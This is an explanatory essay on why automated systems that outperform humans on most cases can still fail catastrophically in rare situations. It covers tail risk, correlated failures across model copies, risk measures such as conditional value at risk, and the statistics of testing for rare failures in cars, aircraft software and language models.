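# Why a system that outperforms humans on 99 percent of cases can still fail catastrophically in rare situations

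## What it means to be better than humans on 99 percent of cases

People usually call a machine "better than humans" at a task because of its results over many ordinary cases. This can be true even if, in a few unusual cases, the machine does far more damage than a person would have done. The problem arises wherever people hand decisions to automated systems, including cars, medical software, trading programs, weapons, and AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Safety engineers, statisticians, machine-learning researchers and military analysts have each studied part of it.

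The computers aboard a modern fighter aircraft navigate and manage its systems more reliably than a pilot could by hand. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) describes how eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed how the software would behave at the date line, even though everybody knew the line existed.

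### Three readings of "99 percent"

The phrase "better on 99 percent of cases" can refer to a win rate, accuracy, or an average score, and people switch between these meanings without noticing.

A win rate comes from head-to-head comparisons. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a test that the AI company OpenAI built from real office work in 44 occupations. Professionals ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by a human expert and some by an AI model. The best model in autumn 2025 won or tied 47.6 percent of the time, and later models have gone well past half. At 99 percent, graders would prefer the AI's report or spreadsheet 99 times in 100, but that figure would not measure how good the winning work was or how bad the one losing piece was.

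Accuracy is the share of cases on which the machine gives the right answer, regardless of how humans perform. If a machine is right 99 percent of the time and people are right 99.5 percent of the time, the machine can beat them on at most one case in 200, because it can win only where they err. A machine can also have a high win rate without being accurate. Suppose a forecaster misses the height of a river by 30 centimetres every day, and a program misses it by 20. The program wins every day, but both give a wrong answer to anyone who needs the height to within 10 centimetres.

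An average score depends on the size of each success and failure. A program that wins 99 times by one point and loses once by 200 points is behind on average. If it instead loses 99 times by one point and wins once by 200, it is ahead on average despite a win rate of 1 percent. A more accurate system can likewise have a worse average outcome. If a dispensing machine gets one prescription in 100 wrong, each time with a tenfold overdose, and a pharmacist gets five in 100 wrong, each time by misspelling a name on the label, the machine is right more often but does much more harm.

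GDPval is unusual in including some data on how serious errors are. Patwardhan and colleagues took the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human expert and asked other experts how bad the model's work was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3 percent were "catastrophic", a category that included wrong diagnoses, advice to commit fraud and suggestions that would cause physical harm. The raters graded only the model's losses, so there is no comparable figure for humans. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much time and money the models could save, but they acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

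The meaning of "99 percent of cases" depends on whether a case is, for example, one photograph, one inspected item or one working day. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann describes a program that inspects manufactured items from photographs and classifies 95 percent of the photographs correctly. A large item may need 30 photographs. If one mistake is enough to make the verdict on the item wrong, the chance of a wrong verdict is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. At 99 percent accuracy per photograph, it would still be about 26 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster on a few items, fewer items will be misjudged.

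### Averages, tails and the conditions of use

*You Call This Artificial "Intelligence"?*, part of a collection of AI failures by the American research organisation MITRE, describes early "smart" thermostats that kept houses comfortable until the battery died, and then the houses got extremely cold. *Average performance* is how well a system does across all cases, weighted by how often each occurs. Over a whole year, the thermostat's average performance was very good. The few winter days with a dead battery belong to the *tail*, the rare cases at the far end of a distribution, here those with the largest losses. *Tail risk* is the chance and size of losses from these cases. *Worst-case performance* is how a system does on the cases that are hardest for it, however rare they are. For the thermostat, the worst case might be a battery that dies in the coldest week of January while the owners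 are abroad.

MITRE also describes a woman who fitted a three-dollar screen protector to her phone and found that anyone's fingerprint would unlock it. The protector caused what engineers call *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The reader's failure also shows *brittleness*, the tendency to fail abruptly rather than gradually outside familiar conditions. Scharre gives the example of an alarm clock that rings twelve hours off because someone set it to p.m. instead of a.m.

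Stadelmann uses a drawing to show why a learned system can behave like this. It shows a curve fitted through eleven points that lie roughly on a parabola. Where the points are close together, the fitted curve follows the true one well. In a wide gap between two points, there is no data to constrain the fit, so the curve can be far from the true one, and a very flexible curve, such as a deep neural network, could zigzag wildly. The curve still has a value everywhere in the gap, and the program outputs that value as it would any other. Developers measure accuracy on examples they have held back from training, and then assume that new cases will resemble those. Methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and flagging unfamiliar inputs help, but Stadelmann thinks they do not remove the underlying problem.

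An *adversary* is an opponent who chooses or creates conditions to make a system fail. Researchers have made spectacle frames with a printed pattern that causes face-recognition software to miss the wearer or mistake him for someone else, though an acquaintance would recognise him at once. Almost no one in an ordinary crowd wears such frames, so they hardly affect the software's average performance, but a person who wants to fool the software will wear them every time.

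### Scharre's warning and his case for the machines

Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that automated systems, whether they follow written rules or learn from data, tend to fail badly in situations outside the limits they operate within. He considers this manageable as long as the people using them know those limits. But people see a machine do one task well and assume it can also do a related one. Drivers of early partly automated cars saw them stay in their lanes and assumed they were safe drivers because, as Scharre put it, "If a human drove that way, we'd say they're a safe driver." Some of the cars then hit concrete barriers, parked vehicles and fire trucks, and people died.

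In people, skill at one task is reasonable evidence of skill at related tasks, because human skills tend to come in bundles. It is poor evidence in machines, which make different mistakes from humans. Stadelmann gives the example of an old riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because he is her son, which confuses listeners who assume that surgeons are men. Someone changed the riddle to state plainly that the surgeon was the boy's father, then gave it to a "reasoning" AI model. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, because the training text was full of the familiar version, which made the familiar answer overwhelmingly likely. Scharre compares two related tasks with more serious consequences. He expects machines to become better than people at telling from a drone whether a man in a dark alley holds a rifle or a rake, since this requires only enough labelled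 pictures. Judging whether the man is an enemy fighter is harder, because civilians in some places carry rifles against thieves, and a man with a shovel may just have buried a bomb. A score of 99 percent on telling rifles from rakes is no evidence that a machine can make that harder judgement.

Scharre called the best argument for using AI in war "super strong". The argument is that people fight wars terribly, killing civilians through war crimes, accidents and imprecise weapons, and that AI could do better, much as self-driving cars should save lives on the road. His main evidence is the history of guided bombs. In the Second World War, air forces had to drop enormous quantities of explosive on a city to destroy one bridge or factory, and American crews who tried to aim at industrial targets in Germany could not aim well enough. Satellite and laser guidance made bombs more accurate, so fewer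 civilians die when air forces use them. The public has also come to expect fewer deaths. In American debates about drone strikes, some people came to treat zero civilian casualties as the standard, which would have astonished people eighty years earlier.

In his 2016 report, Scharre noted that human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, and argued that even cars that drove themselves only under most conditions could save many lives. A society that waits for a machine without rare disasters accepts those deaths in the meantime. He adds that the military half of the argument holds only if armed forces want to spare civilians, and some do not. That half is also weakened by its reliance on guided bombs, which fly more accurately to targets that a person has picked. Their record is good evidence that machines can aim, but rather weak evidence that they can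 choose targets. Still, the case for machines requires only that they do less harm than tired, frightened or vengeful people, which on many days may not be difficult.

### Comparing two distributions of loss

The warning and the rejoinder can both be correct, since the warning concerns rare conditions and the rejoinder mostly concerns everyday harm. Anyone choosing between a machine and a person would want to know how often each causes harm of every size, from a scratched bumper to several hundred deaths, when doing the same work in the same conditions. This means comparing two whole distributions of loss. The machine may cause small and medium losses less often than people do but the very largest losses more often, and a win rate or an accuracy figure would not show this.

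An average loss computed over every case a system will ever meet would include disasters at their full weight, and the system with the lower average would do less harm in total. In practice, people compute the average from a sample, and a sample without a disaster contains no information about how large one would be. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that the mean is the wrong summary altogether when losses have a long tail, and that the 0.1 percent of cases a system failed are then more informative than its 99.9 percent score. This argument concerns failures that might be irreversible; the mean remains a sensible guide for minor damage such as scratched bumpers.

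Tests that measure more than a single score are fairly new. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rated 15 AI models on twelve measures, including whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run, whether it withstands small disturbances and whether its errors are limited in severity. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The models dated from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that performance in rare cases improves as fast as average performance.

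Humans also fail catastrophically in rare situations. In June 2009, the airspeed indicators of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the pilots stalled it and it crashed into the sea, killing all 228 people aboard. Scharre puts part of the blame on confusing displays and opaque automation. Such mixed causes are common, so human and machine losses are harder to separate than a comparison of the two suggests.

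The tails differ partly because copies of a program share its flaws. This makes them prone to *correlated failure*, in which many copies fail at once from the same cause, as the eight F-22s did. People share training and orders, so their errors are not fully independent either, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake in the same way. He concludes that a weapon could fail less often than a human-controlled one and still be the more dangerous choice, because a whole fleet might fail together. The loss distribution for a system with many copies should therefore count losses across the whole fleet.

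The baseline for measuring losses also matters. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish performance that merely falls short of the best possible from performance that leaves people worse off than if nobody had deployed the system. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental in this second sense, but hardly catastrophic. They measure catastrophe by how far the outcome falls from the no-deployment baseline towards the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. They reject worst-case value as a measure because it describes what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, while their concern is harm as a by-product of some other goal. For a machine that takes over a human job, their baseline is the human record, including its accidents. However, because their formula defines performance as an expected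 value, a system that does great good almost always but ruins everything once in a thousand times could stay above the baseline and never count as catastrophic.

No one has the full distributions of human and system losses for any important task, so researchers use several methods that each give part of the picture. Mathematicians can prove what follows if losses have a certain distribution, but not which distribution they have. Statistical testing can put an upper limit on how often a system fails under conditions like those of the test. Laboratory experimenters can change one condition, or let an opponent search for weak points, and see what breaks, though usually in a setting simpler than the real world. Records of cars, markets and air defences contain real losses, sometimes with a human rate for comparison, but the worst events are few and each has several causes. Intelligence cases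 show what determined opponents do over years, though the evidence comes mostly from files that somebody selected for release. Studies of human supervisors test whether the person at the controls would catch a failure in time.

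## The arithmetic of rare, large losses

Suppose a port is deciding whether to let a program run its cranes. On an ordinary lift, the program saves 10 dollars compared with a human driver. On a few lifts something confuses it, perhaps a swinging load or a worn marking, and it does more damage than a driver would have done. Call the share of these bad lifts q, the program's gain on an ordinary lift g, and its extra loss on a bad one L. The program gains g on a share 1 − q of lifts and loses L on the rest, so its average advantage per lift is

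(1 − q)g − qL

Suppose a program saves g dollars compared with the driver on an ordinary lift, loses L dollars compared with the driver on a bad one, and a fraction q of its lifts are bad. The program is better on average only if (1 − q)g > qL, or equivalently L/g < (1 − q)/q. At q = 1 percent, the right-hand side is 99, so a program that beats the driver on 99 lifts in 100 is ahead as long as a bad lift costs less than 99 times what the program saves on an ordinary one. With a saving of 10 dollars per ordinary lift, that limit is 990 dollars. If a bad lift costs an extra 100,000 dollars, the program is ahead only if fewer than about one lift in 10,000 goes wrong.

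*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) divides expected loss into the chance that a system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. If an emergency stop catches nine in ten of the crane program's mistakes before the load moves, q falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The port can then tolerate losses of up to 999 times the ordinary gain, although the program is no more accurate. Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate does not depend on how much an operator automates, but they concede that it may, since heavily automated systems make more decisions and so meet more unusual cases.

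The formula can also be used to calculate the loss from rejecting the program out of caution. If a bad lift costs an extra 200 dollars, so that L/g = 20, the program at q = 1 percent gains 0.99g − 0.20g = 0.79g, or 7.90 dollars a lift. A port that keeps its drivers to avoid the bad lifts gives up 7.9 million dollars over a million lifts. If g and L are measured in lives, the same subtraction gives the number of deaths a delay would cause.

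### When an opponent chooses the cases

So far q has depended only on the port's ordinary traffic. If a saboteur discovers that a pattern of reflective tape confuses the program and starts taping containers, q rises, even though the program is the same and L/g is still 20. The program breaks even at q = 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. At 10 percent, its average gain per lift is 0.9g − 2g = −1.1g, a loss of 11 dollars.

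If the tape always works, and 1 percent of the other lifts go wrong anyway, the saboteur can wipe out the program's advantage by taping about 3.8 percent of containers. If the tape works half the time, he needs to tape about 7.7 percent.

In the limiting case he can create a bad lift whenever he likes, and he will pick the most damaging kind. How often a case occurs in ordinary traffic then no longer matters, and expected loss gives way to a maximum:

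loss under attack = the largest loss(x) over all cases x that the opponent can bring about

A condition that would arise by chance once in a billion lifts now matters as much as one that arises daily, if he can produce it.

Most real opponents fall between chance and this limit. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi et al., 2025) treats the problem as a game in which a controller picks a rule to minimise loss and an adversary picks conditions, within a permitted set, to maximise it. The result is the ordinary expected loss if the set contains only the ordinary traffic, and the maximum loss if it contains every mix of cases the opponent could create. The hard part is deciding what belongs in the set, which depends on the opponent's access, money and fear of getting caught.

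Cost can deter an opponent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated betting markets in which eight of ten AI traders bet against the truth. When these traders could skip bets that the market price made expensive, they skipped about 45 percent of them, and the market's accuracy rose from 55 to 77 percent. Begin and colleagues regard this as an upper bound because their agents were overconfident.

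An opponent can also bribe, threaten or deceive a crane driver. A fair comparison is therefore between the worst harm he can cause by attacking the program and the worst he can cause through the driver. These may be quite different cases, so L, which compares the program and the driver on the same lift, is no longer the right quantity. The program may well do better in this comparison, since nobody can bribe it. But a trick that works on one copy of a program usually works on all of them, whereas a driver who takes a bribe compromises only one crane.

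### Failures that arrive together

Imagine 1,000 such cranes in ports around the world, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, ten fail on an average day, give or take about three. More than 20 fail on roughly one day in 660, and the chance that all of them fail on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Now suppose that all failures come from one shared cause, such as a faulty software update, that stops every crane on 1 percent of days. Each crane still fails 1 percent of the time and the average is still ten a day, but the chance that all of them fail on the same day is now 1 in 100.

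The break-even formula treats these fleets as equal, which is correct only if 1,000 failures on one day cost the same as 1,000 failures spread over 100 days. That is about right for scratched paint, but not when the harm grows faster than the number of failures because repair crews or spare cranes run out. If a day's cost rises with the square of the number of failures, the shared-cause fleet costs 91 times as much on average.

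*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives a financial example of the same effect. A bet pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of a price movement. Over seven days, a trader gains 2 if the price moves by 1 on five days and doesn't move on the other two. The trader loses 18 if the price moves by 5 on one day and doesn't move on the other six, although the average movement is the same.

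Some losses also prevent all later gains. Taleb contrasts 100 people who each gamble at a casino with one person who gambles there for 100 days. If the 28th person goes bust, the others can still play, but a lone gambler who goes bust on day 28 can't play on any of the remaining days. A fleet with a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of an irrecoverable failure has about a two-thirds chance of having one within 30 years. An average that includes gains after such a failure is too high.

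Real fleets lie between full independence and a single shared cause. If the errors of any two units have correlation ρ, then N units carry as much independent information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

units would. Begin and colleagues applied this formula to copies of a small language model that traded on the answers to factual questions. The correlation was 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and by the formula 1,000 copies would also be worth about 1.4. Adding copies, up to 40, did not make the market more accurate than one model alone. On most questions nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. Mixing two model families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which still left ten agents worth only about 2.2. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have inflated these figures.

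A low correlation can also be misleading. Suppose each crane still fails on 1 percent of days, almost always independently of the others, but once in 10,000 days a shared fault stops all 1,000. The correlation is then only about 0.01, and the formula gives about 91 independent units. Yet total failure, which was practically impossible under independence, now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day. The risk of disaster depends on how units behave together in extreme conditions, which statisticians call *tail dependence*, and a correlation taken over ordinary days measures this poorly.

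Buying models from several suppliers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The paper also simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been independent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some answers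 may have leaked into the training data.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that any finding of "too much" agreement depends on what one assumes independence looks like and which models and questions one includes. Some questions are hard for people and models alike. This is a fair objection to treating 60 percent as a measure of shared design. It matters less to someone who relies on several models to catch each other's mistakes, because the models will miss the same ones whatever the reason.

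A scoring rule shared by many decision-makers can look best to each of them and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this in 2021, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts. But in Peng and Garg's model of hiring, which Kim and colleagues also discuss, applicants do better on average under a shared rule, because those it favours get several offers to choose from.

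### Measuring the worst cases

The two crane fleets have the same mean, so telling them apart requires a measure of the tail. Banks have long used *value at risk*, the loss that a system exceeds in no more than a chosen share of cases. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) explains that this measure is weak because it ignores the size of losses beyond that point. *Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent.

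| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day with no failure | 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Value at risk, 1 percent | 18 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, 1 percent | about 19 | 1,000 |

The shared-cause fleet looks perfectly safe by value at risk, which is zero because the fleet has losses on exactly 1 percent of days. If two such fleets with separate causes are combined, value at risk jumps to 1,000, because the chance of a loss on a given day rises to just under 2 percent. Conditional value at risk does not have this defect, because its value for a combination is never higher than the sum of the values for the parts.

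The usual formula for conditional value at risk averages all losses at least as large as the value at risk. For the shared-cause fleet this goes wrong, because every day has at least zero failures and the answer comes out as 10. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) also gives a version that works for distributions with such jumps. For the worst share p of cases, it is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

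t + (average excess of the loss over t) / p

where days with losses below t count as zero excess. With t = 0 and p = 1 percent this is 10/0.01, or 1,000.

At p = 100 percent the measure equals the ordinary mean, as *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes, and as p shrinks towards zero it approaches the maximum loss, which is what matters against an unconstrained opponent. The estimate can still be wrong if the data contain too few failures. A port that kept records of the shared-cause fleet for 100 days would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures, in which case it would estimate the risk as zero.

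### Heavy-tailed losses

Statisticians can calculate how many trials it takes to see a rare failure, but past failures do not establish how bad the next one may be. Losses are *heavy-tailed* when the chance of a very large one falls so slowly with size that a single loss can make up most of the total. Taleb contrasts wealth, which is heavy-tailed, with height, which is not. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If two people together own 36 million dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

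The standard example is the Pareto distribution. With losses measured in units of the smallest one, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = x^(−α)

The lower the exponent α, the heavier the tail. The mean is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and otherwise infinite. Taleb matches the "80/20" rule, under which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land, to an exponent of about 1.14. At that exponent, half of all losses are below 1.8, but the mean is 8.1, and about nine losses in ten are smaller than the mean.

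Suppose the port records 100 losses from this distribution. There is an even chance that none of them exceeds 78. If none does, the expected sample average is 3.7, less than half the true mean, because losses above 78 contribute more than half of that mean. With 10,000 losses, the corresponding average is 5.6, and with a million it is 6.7. If human drivers lose an average of 6 when they fail, the port could easily record 10,000 machine failures and wrongly conclude that the machine's failures are milder on average than the drivers'.

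In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculates that when losses follow an 80/20 distribution, in which 20 percent of events cause 80 percent of the total loss, their average needs about 10¹¹ observations to become as stable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. With a lighter tail (a tail exponent of α = 3), it still takes 543 observations.

Epidemics and wars show this pattern. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They then fitted a curve to the largest epidemics to account for ones that could happen but have not, capping deaths at the world's population. This raised the estimated average to about 7 million. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*,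 applied the same method to 565 conflicts over two thousand years and estimated that the true average was at least 1.5 times the recorded one.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputes the first of these results. He fitted a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, to the same 72 epidemics and found that it described them at least as well. Samples simulated from it resembled the real data on each of Cirillo and Taleb's checks. The exact shape of the tail is therefore unproven, and 72 events may never be enough to determine it. But the practical warning does not depend on the shape. Cutting off Corral's fitted curve at the world's population gives a mean of about 11 million deaths, more than double the average in the data.

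Most machine failures don't spread the way epidemics and wars do. A crane, for example, can kill only the people near it. Heavy tails are more plausible where one failure sets off others, as in a trading network or a military confrontation, or where many copies of a system share a fault. Cirillo and Taleb mention a closer parallel, firms' losses from operational failures, which they describe as similarly erratic. Navaie's case against the mean is strong for systems whose failures can spread or recur across copies, but rather weak for a single crane.

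### When the average is a good guide

The arithmetic often favours the machine. If a lift by the crane program can never cost more than an extra 500 dollars, then at q = 1 percent the program is ahead by at least 4.90 dollars a lift on average, however the losses below that cap are distributed. Even Taleb, who is very wary of averages, accepts risky decisions when the maximum loss is limited. Operators can sometimes limit the loss themselves, for instance by keeping people out from under the load.

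When errors are independent, the combined losses of a large fleet stay close to their average, so an insurer can price them. Ten scattered failures a day also give engineers something to study and repair, while a fleet with one shared flaw may run for months with no sign of a problem.

If nobody selects the cases, a value of q measured in ordinary traffic remains valid as long as the traffic stays the same. Wind and rain are not aimed at the program's weak points, so the port would not have to plan for the maximum. But they can change with the seasons, and the port would have to measure q again after a distribution shift.

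The program can also be better on average because the human tail is worse. Human disasters that the program would have avoided count as gains for the program, but they are easy to leave out. Suppose the program gains g on 98 percent of lifts. On another 1 percent, it prevents a loss of 150g that a tired driver would have caused, and on the last 1 percent it causes an extra loss of 200g. Its average advantage is 0.98g + 1.5g − 2g = 0.48g. Anyone who counted only the program's disasters would get 0.99g − 2g = −1.01g and reject it.

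A short record understates disasters caused by people for the same reason it understates those caused by machines. People started all 565 conflicts in Cirillo and Taleb's data.

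## How much testing can reveal about rare failures

To use the break-even formula, the port needs to know q, the share of lifts that are bad. In the costliest example, q had to stay below about 1 in 10,000. The port can estimate q by running the program for a while and counting the bad lifts, but a good program may well produce none. The port then has to decide how much it can conclude about q from a trial with no bad lifts.

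### The rule of three

Suppose each lift goes wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n lifts in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have given the clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

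p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 100 clean lifts, the port can say with 95 percent confidence only that p is below about 3 percent. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 clean lifts. If one lift fails along the way, it needs about 47,000 lifts in total.

A port that requires zero failures in the test will also reject many programs that would have done better than its drivers. A program that fails on average once in 30,000 lifts is three times as safe as the port requires, yet it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 30,000 lifts without a failure.

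The rule puts a bound on how often failures happen, but not on their severity, which may matter more when losses are heavy-tailed. It also assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand cranes running for 30 days provide 30,000 crane-days, but if they share a fault that depends on the date, the port has tested for that fault only 30 times. The F-22s could have flown any number of hours without revealing their fault if they never crossed the date line.

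### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile is a trial, the number of miles a car must drive without a death to show, with confidence C, that its death rate per mile is no higher than F is

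n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without killing anyone. By the same rule, that record was compatible with any death rate from zero to 200 times the human one.

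Testing takes longer if the cars' record is not perfect. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars kill people at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 percent would require the fleet to drive until about 96 people had died. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. The estimate would take even longer for safer cars, because deaths would be less frequent.

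Less serious harms are much easier to measure than deaths because they are more common. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without a crash or injury would be enough to show that a car matches them on either measure. A developer can show that its car has fewer ordinary crashes long before it can show anything about deaths. To infer that the car also causes fewer deaths, the developer has to assume that deaths fall along with crashes. That may be true, but it would be false for a car that avoids ordinary crashes and still fails catastrophically in rare situations.

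Derek Jones, who studies software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly". In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, he asked why anyone would test with only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large is closer to a product on sale than to a test, and the public would share the road with it before anyone knew how safe it was. Putting that many cars on the road may still be the better choice. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that cars might become as safe as the average human driver sooner that way and save more lives overall, although a backlash after an early crash could stop the industry.

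### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. The usual requirement for a civil airliner is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why this is not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

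In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test for such a rate. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a program that is allowed a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

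Littlewood and Strigini put the question in terms of what an observer should believe after a clean test. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require first observing a billion such hours, unless there was already good reason to trust the program. Littlewood and Strigini found that, for software, reasons such as simple design and a long record with similar products are too weak to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

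Fixing the faults found during testing helps less and less as testing goes on, because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones seldom appear. In a military command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time had to grow nearly twelvefold to make the average time between failures 3.6 times as long. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Since a repair can introduce a new fault, engineers also have to run the repaired program for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one.

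Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in several billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that two could actually fail together once in 10 million hours, and a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal the difference. In the best-known experiment on the question, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if failures were independent. Inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others, much as language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

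Software can still be very reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, and engineers knew this because so many switches had run for so long. But the network had a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Sometimes the requirement is much easier to meet. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons are known to be prone to error, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If surgeons made a certain serious error in one operation in 100, the rule of three would require only 300 operations without that error. Slow systems are easier to test as well. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing could show that a program meets the aircraft standard if it makes one decision a day and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test.

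All these calculations assume that the system will be used as it was tested. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another. In a message that Derek Jones quotes in his post, Strigini conceded that the assumption is normally wrong. He still thinks the calculation is worthwhile, because a safety claim that fails even under this assumption is certainly too optimistic.

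### Forecasting from near misses

Companies that release language models face the problem on a larger scale. A typical safety test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while the most widely used models answer billions a day. But language models are easier to test than cars in one way, because testers can repeat the same query many times. If a model gives a harmful answer to a query once in 1,000 tries, a single try will probably miss it, but many tries can reveal the risk.

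Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecast on this. They start with a test set of, say, 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries the model will meet in use. For each query they measure the *elicitation probability* p, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then turn each probability into a score,

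ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and sort the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score is one that roughly one query in 1,000 would reach, the second is one that roughly two in 1,000 would reach, and so on. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of these fractions against them, and fit a straight line:

ln(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the worst of n future queries, they extend the line until the fraction is 1/n, read off the score at that point, and convert it back into a probability.

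Suppose the line shows that one query in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁸ chance of drawing a harmful answer, and one query in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and if the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by a quarter of its current value. The worst of 10,000 queries should then draw a harmful answer about once in 32,000 tries, the worst of 100,000 about once in 2,400, and the worst of a million about once in 340. A tester who had asked each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

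The reason to expect a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. In the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, the far tail is straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues have only a loose argument for why language models should follow the Gumbel pattern, so the main evidence for the method is the accuracy of its predictions.

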